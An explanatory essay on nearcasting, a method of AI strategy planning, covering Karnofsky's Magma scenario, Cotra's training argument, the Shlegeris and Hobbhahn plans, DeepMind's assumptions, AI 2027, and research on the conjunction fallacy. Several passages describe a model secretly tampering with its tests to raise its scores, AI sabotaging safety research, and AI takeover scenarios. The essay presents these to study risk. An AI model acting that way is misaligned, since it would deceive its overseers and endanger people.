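# Nearcasting: planning for advanced AI as if it arrived in a world like today's, then stating how the real world will differ

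## What nearcasting is and what it is for

Nearcasting is a method of planning for advanced AI. The planner assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise similar to today's and answers strategic questions under that assumption, such as what a leading AI company should do with its most powerful system. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, for example by automating most scientific and technological research. The planner then states how the real world will probably differ from the assumed one and what in the answers has to change as a result. A nearcast is one such analysis.

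Holden Karnofsky proposed and named nearcasting in August 2022. He wanted it to inform grantmaking, among other decisions. He had cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and then the funder Open Philanthropy, where he oversaw a team making billions of dollars' worth of grants, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky how AI could take over the world*. He has since moved to the AI company Anthropic, and he discusses his work there in a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

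His difficulty was that many actions that would help under one theory of how AI will develop would do harm under another. *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an earlier post on his blog Cold Takes, describes the clearest case, a conflict between what he calls the "caution" and "competition" frames. People who take the caution frame think the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast. They want governments and investors to stop putting so much money into AI research, and they want the major powers to trust one another more. People who take the competition frame care most about who builds powerful AI first, so they might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up laboratories whose leaders seem wise. They could consider a grant to one of those laboratories among the best a donor can make, while people who take the caution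 frame would object that it funds a race.

Karnofsky put serious weight on both frames, though he expected most people to overrate competition. Accepting a frame does not settle what to do. Someone who fears haste might still want one country to hurry now, so that it gains a lead long enough to slow down later. Much depends on how hard it is to build AI systems that do not pursue objectives of their own (the alignment problem), and the people who had thought about this longest disagreed widely. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, others put it above 95%, and the rest fell almost everywhere in between. A few actions, including technical research on alignment, seemed to him worth taking whichever frame is right, but he could not say whether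 most others were.

The arrival date was just as uncertain. Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. It is hard to write one plan that suits both ends of that range.

The record of AI forecasting gives limited reason to expect that more effort at forecasting would help. Convergence Analysis, an AI governance group, collected some of the evidence. In a large survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI experts disagreed widely, and their answers shifted with the phrasing of the question. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, found that the platform's predictions only narrowly beat chance. A separate analysis of different AI questions found better results but also concluded that such questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute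 later had subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at prediction, argue about existential risks for months, but the two groups did not converge on the questions about AI.

### Forecasting under a premise

Karnofsky avoided this problem by setting aside, at least at first, the question of when transformative AI will arrive. His definition of nearcasting, which *Framing AI strategy* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) quotes in full, allows for more than one starting assumption. One is that transformative AI arrives soon, through methods like those laboratories use now, but Karnofsky says other versions are possible. Every version assumes a world that someone writing today can describe without first inventing decades of history.

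Karnofsky took the idea from election nowcasting. 270toWin's *Electoral maps derived from FiveThirtyEight forecasts* shows three of the projections that the website FiveThirtyEight published during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Two forecast the November 8 vote, one using polls alone and the other adding the economy and historical data. The third, the "now-cast", projected who would win if the country voted that same day. A now-cast is easier to make because the modeller does not have to guess what will happen before the vote. Karnofsky thought it "a bit much" to imagine transformative AI appearing today, so his version has a world *relatively* similar to the present one.

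A now-cast is a conditional forecast, a claim about what will happen if some premise holds. An unconditional forecast is a claim about what will happen, all things considered. For example, a traveller with a flight on Friday evening looks up the drive to the airport on Tuesday morning and finds that it takes forty minutes in current traffic. The traveller can start from that figure but should adjust it for Friday. Rush hour will add twenty minutes, and the drive will be five minutes shorter because roadworks on the route will have finished on Thursday, so the traveller allows fifty-five.

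The same distinction in probabilities: suppose the traveller sets out with a fixed amount of time in hand and would have a 90% chance of catching the flight if Friday's roads were as clear as Tuesday's, but only a 50% chance if they were not. Suppose too that there is a 30% chance of clear roads. Then

P(catch the flight) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62.

The 0.9 is conditional, unlike the 0.62. If Friday is jammed, that only means the premise failed and the other branch applied, not that the 0.9 was wrong.

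A nearcast is a conditional claim, but readers most often misread it as a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. Karnofsky's nearcast concerns a fictional company, Magma, that is perhaps a year away from transformative AI, while his own published figures gave about a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2060. These are consistent because the nearcast works out what follows from a premise. He said in the same essay that he expected reality to depart from that premise, above all in how abruptly the change would come.

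Unlike an election now-cast, which assumes a vote today even though the country won't vote until the last day of the campaign, a nearcast has a premise that could come true, or come close to it. This is partly why Karnofsky thought the exercise was worth more than a warm-up for longer-range forecasting. He argued that the stakes for people planning today are highest in worlds where AI arrives soon, and that repeating the exercise every so often might teach planners something.

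### Stein-Perlman's questions

Karnofsky described the idea and then demonstrated it at length. Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for the research group AI Impacts in February 2023, turned it into a procedure short enough to fit on a card. In paraphrase, the questions run:

1. What does a near future look like in which someone could build powerful AI?
2. What should we be trying to achieve in that world?
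3. What important things could the relevant actors do there, and which facts about the world put those things within their reach?
4. What interventions do we have available in it?
5. In what ways should we expect the real world to be different?
6. How do those differences change our goals and the interventions open to us?

An intervention is something a particular actor can do to change the outcome, such as a research programme, a law or an agreement between companies. The actors Stein-Perlman has in mind are mostly AI laboratories and states.

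Enabling facts, the conditions that make an action possible, are an important part of the plan. Stein-Perlman notes that some actions are possible only if a laboratory's AI has certain capabilities, while others require that most people hold a particular belief about what AI can do, or that every major laboratory takes the risk seriously. One of Karnofsky's examples, which Stein-Perlman reproduces in a footnote, is a deal in which the leading company merges with its competitors or lets them hold shares in it, so that everyone has less reason to race. Such deals could become easier once it is clear which company will lead. In 2022, Karnofsky thought companies had radically different estimates of that. Stating this condition alongside the proposal lets planners ask whether it will be met and whether anyone could bring it about sooner.

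The order of the questions also matters, because the planner reaches the real future only at the fifth, when there is already a definite set of goals and actions to correct. Someone who plans directly for 2050 has to settle all the differences from today's world at the start, and will probably settle some of them without noticing. Suppose a planner believes, without ever having said so, that governments will have taken over the main AI projects by the time the technology matters. A direct plan for 2050 would include that belief without stating it. But the belief contradicts the premise of a nearcast, because companies own the leading projects today, so the planner has to write it down as a difference and explain how it affects the plan.

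Stein-Perlman claims two uses for the method. The first is predicting relevant events concretely. The second is forcing people to notice how they think the future will differ from the present, and how the difference matters. Concrete predictions made under the premise are directly useful as predictions only so far as the real world ends up resembling it. Noticing expected differences is useful even to a planner who is sure the premise is false, and it requires the premise to be false somewhere, or there would be no differences to find. A person who thinks transformative AI is forty years off therefore has some reason to nearcast, though a weaker one than a person who expects it in three.

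There was little evidence for either use when Stein-Perlman wrote. Stein-Perlman discusses nearcasting briefly in a survey of ten ways to think about AI strategy and labels the whole survey exploratory and "brainstormy". Karnofsky called the benefits he listed speculative. They offer a reasonable argument that the procedure ought to help.

### Scenario planning and backcasting

Scenario planning is the best established of the older methods related to nearcasting, and it has a large management literature. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, call it critical for strategists in times of radical uncertainty. A scenario planner checks how a strategy fares in several plausible futures, whereas a nearcaster works through one in detail and then adjusts it to cover others.

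A nearcaster works with a single world, fixing nearly everything at its present value, and so avoids having to compare a large number of scenarios. Convergence Analysis's review of scenario methods for AI shows how quickly that number can grow. Three possible arrival dates and three levels of alignment difficulty make nine scenarios, which a person can think through one at a time. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield, studying whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops, used a handful of variables that combine in 486 ways, and mostly considered the variables separately instead. Kyle Kilian and colleagues listed 14 variables with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They used a computer and a survey of experts to reduce these to four, which are therefore only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. The drawback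 of using a single world is that some effects appear only when several things change together, and a planner who corrects for one difference at a time can miss them. For example, Convergence Analysis notes that a later arrival might look better than an earlier one in general, but the earlier arrival might be preferable if alignment turned out to be easy.

Backcasting works in the opposite direction, from a desired end back to the steps that would lead there. Stein-Perlman describes a very similar method, called "theories of victory", in which the planner pictures a future that goes well, identifies the conditions that made it go well, and looks for ways to bring them about. A nearcaster instead starts from present conditions and has no guarantee that any route from them ends well.

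### The dispute over the name

A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected to the word "nearcasting", writing that the usage "feels pretty fake". The commenter argued that nowcasting is a real practice because election modellers and meteorologists have decent feedback and a record of successful forecasts, from which a nowcast extrapolates a little. Strategists thinking about transformative AI have poor feedback, so in the commenter's view a name that sounds like forecasting gives their work undeserved credibility. The commenter was especially uneasy about Karnofsky using the term in later posts without explaining it, and suggested replacing it with "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, while conceding that this name was not perfect.

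Election forecasting has the kind of record the commenter had in mind. *The 2016 Pollyvote Popular Vote Forecast* (2016) compares the average errors of several methods over the last hundred days of a campaign. In earlier elections, polls missed the popular vote by an average of 2.8 percentage points, while PollyVote, which combines different kinds of forecasts, missed by 1.0. In 2016, the polls' average error fell to 1.6 points and PollyVote's rose to 1.9, so past accuracy is an imperfect guide to which method will be more accurate next time. Still, anyone who relies on an election forecast can look up roughly how large the errors of such forecasts tend to be, and in 2022 nobody could do that for a nearcast.

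Karnofsky had conceded much of this in the essay. He expected any nearcast to look "pretty silly" in some respects with hindsight, and he thought the method far less trustworthy than good natural science. But he disagreed with the commenter about how much a track record should count. He thought the records of whole styles of thinking are mostly inconclusive, and that valuable work has often come from people who took up a neglected question and tried to be reasonable about it, without worrying whether their method had an established record.

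The commenter seems right that the name borrows credibility from election forecasting. Nearcasting for AI has the same logical form, a forecast under the premise that little else changes, but not the tested accuracy. "SPARTA" would have been less misleading in that respect, although it classes the method as scenario planning and so hides nearcasting's distinguishing feature, its reliance on a single world. The name "nearcasting" survived anyway, and Stein-Perlman was using it without complaint within six months.

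Another reader accepted the approach but worried about its rigour. Because this kind of theoretical work has so many variables and so little data to check them against, the reader wanted it to meet some minimum standards, including first spelling out the assumptions and then keeping track of arguments and rebuttals.

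## Choosing what to hold fixed and what to change

The planner starts a nearcast by writing a premise, the set of conditions that the rest of the analysis takes as given. Most of these conditions keep some feature of today's world, but the planner has to add transformative AI and whatever else the strategic question requires. For instance, to ask what a company should do in the last year before transformative AI, the planner has to suppose that a company is in that position and knows it. Everything else stays as it is today by default.

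Some conditions are safer to write down than others. Karnofsky compares this to the weather, where we can reasonably predict that the world will warm over the coming decades but not whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He also trusts predictions about what will become possible at a given price more than predictions about which products people will use or how they will live. By that standard, "AI can do most scientific research" is a better condition than "most hospitals have replaced their radiologists", which also depends on regulators, insurers and patients.

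### The Magma premise

Karnofsky took most of his premise from his colleague Ajeya Cotra. Her *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) tells a story about a company called Magma that trains a single powerful model. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) kept Magma and asked what it could do about the danger she described. He wrote about one company "purely for convenience", since he would have said largely the same things about any other leading laboratory. Using one company is reasonable for advice about how a laboratory should train and test its own models, but less safe for anything that depends on how laboratories react to one another.

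Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year, and they have not already built it without noticing. They would use what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. The company trains one large neural network on many difficult tasks, such as software development, novel-writing, game play and forecasting. Each attempt gets a score, either from people who approve or disapprove of the result or from automated tests. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts the network to do better on similar inputs. For a programming task, a person describes what the program should do, the network writes the code, and the score depends on whether the code works, is readable and does only what was asked. After enough rounds, the network is good at earning high scores on a wide range of tasks.

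The danger in the nearcast comes from this condition. Suppose the network writes code that secretly tampers with the testing environment to make the program appear to perform better than it does. If nobody notices, the score goes up and training makes similar tricks more likely. Cotra argues that a sufficiently capable model trained this way would, by default, end up trying to take control from humans. Karnofsky assumes roughly this problem in his nearcast, so a reader who thinks Cotra is wrong is disputing his premise rather than his conclusions.

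Cotra's argument rests on three assumptions of its own. The first is that AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can. The second is that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce models that can advance science on their own. The third is that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover. She considered the second plausible enough to be worth examining in detail. She adopted the first and third as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them, and left Karnofsky to relax them.

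He does this by letting Magma hold a system back for 6 to 24 months longer than it otherwise would, for the sake of safety, without worrying that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe system in the meantime. Magma might have this time because it is well ahead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Karnofsky's *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) explains in a footnote that the figure covers only the period in which nobody else is likely to deploy anything comparable to Magma's first transformative systems. The scenario could go on for longer if Magma stays ahead.

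The nearcast poses a problem only if Magma has some slack, but a limited amount. If it had none, it could only deploy at once or watch someone else do it, and if it had unlimited slack, it could wait until researchers knew how to make the system safe.

The remaining conditions keep the world close to that of 2022. Researchers may have found better designs for neural networks, but they still train them by trial and error and know little about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it cannot yet fully automate research or give anyone an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Economic growth has not passed 30% a year, which Karnofsky puts at very roughly ten times the current world rate. At 30%, an economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

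When Karnofsky turned from making Magma's systems safe to deciding how to use them, he added a second actor, IAIA, a hypothetical agency that monitors AI projects and acts against dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a body set up by treaty. He assumed that IAIA and Magma both do what is actually good for humanity, and that each believes this of the other. He called this setup "relatively rosy" and defended it as a way to bring out as many strategies as possible. It does that, but it also departs further from the present than anything else in the premise except transformative AI itself. He acknowledged that IAIA was unlike any existing actor, so any plan that depends on it needs an account of who would create it.

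### Why the premise implies a fast takeoff

Karnofsky checked whether his conditions fit together and found that two of them imply a third. If little has changed since 2022 and transformative AI is about a year away, then the world has to go from familiar to radically different very quickly, which is called a fast takeoff.

Suppose, as an invented example, that economic growth starts at 3% a year, that the growth rate doubles every three years once AI begins to matter, and that transformative AI arrives when growth reaches 30%. That would take about ten years, and one year before the end growth would already be about 24%, in a world very unlike today's. For growth to still be 4% with one year left, it would have to rise more than sevenfold in that year.

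Karnofsky thought the transition would be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite as fast as his premise requires. He kept the premise partly because a fast takeoff is easier to picture. Most things still look familiar during the crucial period, and the scenario centres on a few momentous decisions, such as whether to deploy a very powerful system. In a slower takeoff, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a model slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than the ones already on sale. Karnofsky thought it better to understand the momentous decision first and generalise from it. He also thought that takeoff is likely to be faster the sooner transformative AI arrives, and that thinking ahead helps most if it arrives early.

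Cotra also gave up some realism for simplicity. She assumed that AI had not already sped up research before Magma deployed its model, because working out the effects of such a speed-up would be a distraction. She set the story in the near future, often picturing the late 2020s, and put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%. She thought a slower path was more likely, in which companies would train their models continuously over many years, with no real line between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's. She believed that her conclusions would still hold in a more realistic story unless the added realism changed one of her three assumptions.

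That seems right about the incentive Cotra describes, since a model can earn a higher score by deceiving its judges whether progress is fast or slow. It is less clearly right about how much danger results, because Cotra found the fast version scarier, as it leaves less time to develop safer training methods or experiment on weaker models. A planner who borrows the Magma premise should be most careful with advice about a single decision to deploy, because a slow takeoff may not involve one.

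### Other choices and their costs

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, borrowed Magma for a 2023 conference talk and focused on an interval of a year or two. AI is not very important at the start, and by the end the economy is doubling every month or so. He does not consider earlier problems his to solve, and he expects that after the interval AI systems will be making so many decisions so quickly that he can no longer help. He based the length on a guess about takeoff, which is that AI systems will have little ability to seize power two years before the most dramatic changes and a good deal afterwards. He also assumes that if Magma does not use its AI, there is a large risk that somebody else's will cause a catastrophe.

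This lets a researcher quickly test any proposed problem by asking whether it arises inside the interval. Shlegeris also said which of his restrictions he trusted. He was comfortable assuming that a laboratory would end up in Magma's position, and fairly comfortable with his picture of its safety plan. He was uncomfortable assuming that the laboratory would handle the danger sensibly, because he found it quite plausible that a takeover would happen after a company had barely tried to prevent one.

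Shlegeris came to regret the tone of the talk. In an introduction to the transcript, he wrote that if laboratories deployed transformative AI within ten years after following a plan like his, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 10–20%, which he called unacceptable. He wished he had presented the plan as one for dire circumstances, and he had become more hopeful about changing those circumstances, for example by automating research over a decade instead of a year. That option was hard to see in his original plan because a plan can't change what its planner holds fixed, and he had fixed the length of the interval.

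*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets a much tighter limit on delay. Hobbhahn imagines an AI company that fully expects to build artificial general intelligence by 2027. It promises to carry out his plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months, whereas Magma has six months to two years. He also assumes that AI can reliably do eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that by 2028 companies have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. These are his median dates, but he asks sceptical readers to grant only that they are plausible, with a probability above about 10%.

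He chose unfavourable conditions for the rest of the scenario. Researchers achieve no major breakthrough in making AI safe and have only improved versions of the tools they had in January 2025. Governments sign no major treaty, and neither the United States nor Britain passes a sweeping law. The leading systems are still transformers trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, though people may no longer be able to follow the reasoning that the models write out before they answer. Nobody is willing to stop racing. A plan that works under these conditions should also work under more favourable ones, so the scenario is useful for deciding what to do at a minimum.

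Hobbhahn found an inconsistency in the result. He wanted companies to accept up to twice the cost for ordinary uses, and up to five times for high-stakes ones, to keep the models' written reasoning understandable. A company that refuses to wait longer than three months might also refuse to pay for that. He also pictures the United States government and military protecting the leading project, which is slightly awkward because it would be a considerable change in what the government does, even if it took no treaty or large new law.

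*What's the short timeline plan?* assumes that governments will not react in time. In a comment, Akash accepted this as reasonable but pointed out that it leads the plan to leave out most of the work that could make the American government more likely to step in, or more likely to do something useful if it did. Akash thought the government's reaction was very hard to predict, and cited the sudden rise in official interest after ChatGPT, which many people had not seen coming. Akash proposed a second plan that starts from the opposite assumption, with technical tools too weak and governments doing most of the work. Two short nearcasts with opposite assumptions would probably be more informative than one long one, because a planner could see which recommendations appear in both.

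Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, take more care than the others over what follows if a premise is false. They set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI, and although they do not call it a nearcast, it begins with five assumptions that do the same job:

- Developers go on building leading AI systems with the current methods, which combine more computing power and data, learning and search, and better algorithms.
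- AI does not stop improving when it matches the most capable humans.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that does research could speed up AI progress, which would speed up the research in turn.
- Progress is roughly continuous, with no large jumps in general ability unless there is a large jump in what developers put in.

They give the evidence for each assumption and then its consequence for their work. For example, because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, they focus on safety measures that a company could quickly add to its existing systems, and set aside slower foundational research. They also consider two ways the first assumption could fail. If current methods stop working well, much of the research will matter less, but so will the danger. If a new method replaces them, many of the plans will no longer fit and the company will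 have to rethink its approach from the start.

The last two assumptions seem to conflict, since runaway progress looks like the opposite of continuity. Shah and colleagues reconcile them by measuring continuity against inputs, such as computing power and research effort, and not against the calendar. They use a simple growth model from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Then

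dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1).

Here θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the exponent on A is above 1 and progress accelerates without limit in the model. Each improvement still follows from the research effort behind it, but that effort grows faster and faster. The evidence on which case is realistic is inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues estimated λ/β at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Across several other kinds of software, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so it overestimates the speed of progress.

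The same distinction applies to the Magma premise. A takeoff that is sudden in calendar time could still be gradual relative to inputs, if automated research added a huge amount of effort in the final year. Magma could then test its safety measures on a series of slightly weaker systems, though it would have to work very quickly and probably have AI do much of the testing. If a single training run produced the jump instead, Magma would have no such series to learn from.

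DeepMind's premise is broader than Karnofsky's and less likely to fail because a detail is wrong. It doesn't assume a leading company with a known lead or a set number of months to act. This suits a research agenda that has to remain useful for years, but it helps less if someone wants to know what a company should do in a particular month. DeepMind also limits its planning to AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and Shah and colleagues put off the new dangers of superintelligence until there is more evidence about them. The assumption of continuous progress makes this postponement reasonable. If that assumption failed, developers would face abilities they had not prepared for, with no warning.

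### A checklist for a usable premise

A planner can test a draft premise with four checks.

1. It makes few changes to today's world. Remove each change in turn and see whether any conclusion would be different. If none would, leave the change out.
2. It states every condition the analysis needs, including those that seem too obvious to mention. Stein-Perlman suggests focusing on worlds in which powerful AI takes a lot of resources to build. The Magma premise seems to need something like this, because Magma could hardly count on a lead of six months if anyone could build transformative AI cheaply.
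3. Its conditions are consistent. Describe the year before transformative AI and the year after it, and add anything the conditions force to be true in either, as Karnofsky did with the fast takeoff.
4. Each condition has a rough probability, estimated on the supposition that the earlier ones hold.

Karnofsky, Shlegeris and Hobbhahn did not put a number on each condition when they set out their premises, and neither did DeepMind. An invented example shows what the numbers would add. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance that current methods produce transformative AI within ten years. If that happens, the planner thinks there is a 40% chance of a fast takeoff, and if both happen, a 50% chance that the leading company can afford to wait six months. The chance of all three is

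0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.

The order matters because the conditions are related. The planner might think a fast takeoff is only 20% likely overall but 40% likely if AI arrives early, for the reason Karnofsky gives. Using the overall figure would then wrongly halve the answer from 6% to 3%. Adding a fourth condition with a 50% chance of holding would also halve the answer, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

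## Writing the scenario as concrete events without being misled by it

Once the premise is settled, the planner writes a scenario, a concrete sequence of events that could follow from it. The Magma premise specifies a company, a year and some room for delay, but not what happens from month to month. The planner has to decide who outside the company finds out, which tests its researchers run first and what they do when a model fails one. Making these decisions often exposes gaps in the premise, but it also tends to make the planner believe the story more than the evidence warrants. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s.

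### How five authors wrote AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the arrival of superhuman AI a few months at a time, starting in mid-2025. They aimed for predictive accuracy, so the result is closer to an unconditional forecast than to a nearcast. But a nearcaster can use the same method, since they started from the world of April 2025 and followed it forward only a few years.

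*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company whose competitors are three to nine months behind. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, summarised the plot on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Through 2026, AI systems mostly get better at programming and begin to speed up AI research. In early 2027 they nearly automate programming, and China steals OpenBrain's leading model. Within about a year of automating programming, the company has AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Its staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of people from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. If they keep racing, the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, the company has a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

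Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The team wrote one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and wrote another. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts in a livelier style.

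Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it harder to invent events that lead to a chosen conclusion, because each period has to follow from the one before. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the grimmer ending first, then added the other because they also wanted to show how things could go well from roughly the same starting point.

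"AI 2027" includes numbers wherever possible. It estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). Training Agent-1, a model from late 2025 by the fictional company OpenBrain, takes 4 × 10²⁷, or 200 times as many. A panel beside the text tracks several forecasts as the story advances, and separate supplements explain the reasoning.

The order of the work affected the scenario. The forecasts of computing power came early, and the team built them into the story. The detailed forecasts of timelines and takeoff came later, when moving everything back a year or making the takeoff twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the team made few such changes, and that these later forecasts mainly explain the reasoning behind the story. Meanwhile, Kokotajlo's median date for the decisive acceleration moved from 2027 to 2028,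 according to Alexander's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten. The team kept the story's 2027 date, partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year and partly because changing it would have been annoying.

Lifland also described a problem with choosing the most likely event at every point. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. The likeliest outcome in any given month is that nothing does, so a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome produces two years without a single strange event. But the chance of at least one in 24 months is

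1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52.

A story without surprises is therefore less realistic than one with a surprise, although any particular surprise is improbable. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few surprises, but acknowledged that each one gives critics something to object to.

For the second ending, the authors tried for a while to write a version in which the world avoids disaster even if a pause of two or three months is too short to make AI safe. They had trouble making any such version realistic, because it needed more favourable geopolitics than they could believe in. This is fairly weak evidence that a long pause would be hard to arrange, since a few writers may have failed to think of a way to do it.

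### Turning a sentence into a question

Karnofsky prefers to predict capabilities before uses, and broad trends before details. This approach also helps with choosing events. His example of a risky prediction is that self-driving cars will be common, because the forecaster has to be right about the technology, regulation, and whether the cars beat the alternatives by enough for people to switch. Predicting a technology so extreme that even its minimum economic effects would be enormous is riskier on the engineering but less risky on everything else. A scenario should therefore describe capabilities first, then uses, with wider ranges for the uses.

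Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, partly supports this advice. He foresaw training runs costing $100 million and AI systems that reason step by step in writing, but the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he expected had not appeared by April 2025, according to Alexander. But he also foresaw a political development, sweeping American controls on chip exports, though he expected them in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022.

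Many sentences in a scenario sound like predictions, but nobody could check them. In its entry for mid-2025, *AI 2027* describes many companies finding ways to fit unreliable AI agents into their work. A reader checking this later would have to decide how many companies are "many" and what counts as fitting an agent in. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in an almost 20-year study of expert predictions. Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock usually offered three outcomes that covered every possibility, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

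A planner can treat a vague sentence in the same way. Suppose a scenario set in 2028 includes the sentence "companies come to rely on AI agents". The planner could define "companies" as American companies with at least 250 employees, and "rely on" as having used, in the previous month, software that carried out a task of several steps without a person approving each one. The planner then names a survey that will ask about this, chooses its last release of 2028 as the date for settling the question, and decides that the question is void if the survey stops. The finished question is what share of those companies will report such use: under 20%, from 20% to 50%, or over 50%. The planner might give these answers probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%.

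A nearcast's predictions depend on its premise, so a question that tests them also needs a condition. The planner could ask, "If a leading AI company announces by the end of 2028 that it expects to build transformative AI within a year, will the American government place officials inside that company within six months?" If no company makes the announcement, the question is void. The condition has to be something outsiders can observe. Nobody outside Magma can check whether its leaders have "good reason to believe" that transformative AI is near, so the question has to rely on a public statement instead.

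Each predicted event in a scenario needs an agreed test as well as a date. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, quotes an objection by Ernest Davis to the prediction that AI would have "a PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. Davis suspected that people who make such predictions have no idea what expertise involves in most fields. Without an agreed test, believers and sceptics could both have claimed that December that they were right.

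### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

Every event that the planner adds makes the scenario more useful for discussion and less likely to come true. Suppose a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168,

or about 17%. The writer has chosen the likelier outcome every time and will still be wrong five times out of six.

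This is easy to miss because the story compares well with any single alternative. The chance that it first goes wrong at step one is 20%, at step two 16%, at step three about 13%, and at step eight only 4%. The complete story is therefore the second most likely of the nine possible outcomes. Failure is more likely overall only because there are eight ways to fail, and a person who compares stories one at a time never adds up their probabilities.

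Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that adding a detail can even make an event seem *more* probable. That breaks the conjunction rule, which holds that two things together can't be more probable than either of them alone. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and argued that people make it because they judge how well a description fits Linda instead of how many possibilities it covers.

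In July 1982 they also questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

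The two groups contained different people, so no individual forecaster contradicted himself. The mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a route the first had overlooked, in which case the lower figure might be the mistaken one. The experiment can't settle this, but the two averages cannot both be right, because an event is at least as likely as any one route to it. Scenario writers can check their own estimates the same way. If writing about a route pushes its estimate above the estimate for the event, and the writer sees no reason to raise the event's estimate, then the route's estimate is too high.

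Tversky and Kahneman explain the Polish result by saying that people find it natural to ask how likely an effect is once its cause has happened. The answer, perhaps quite high in this case, then raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Motives work in a similar way. In another problem, students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under investigation. When one of the possible findings was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. The share was 50% when the finding added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. A good scenario writer supplies causes and motives like these. However, Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke the error, and they warned that the results don't show how often people make it in ordinary life.

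Imagining a scenario can make it seem more likely, even without an argument for why it would happen. Before the American election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. In both experiments, also having to explain the imagined event made little difference to students' answers.

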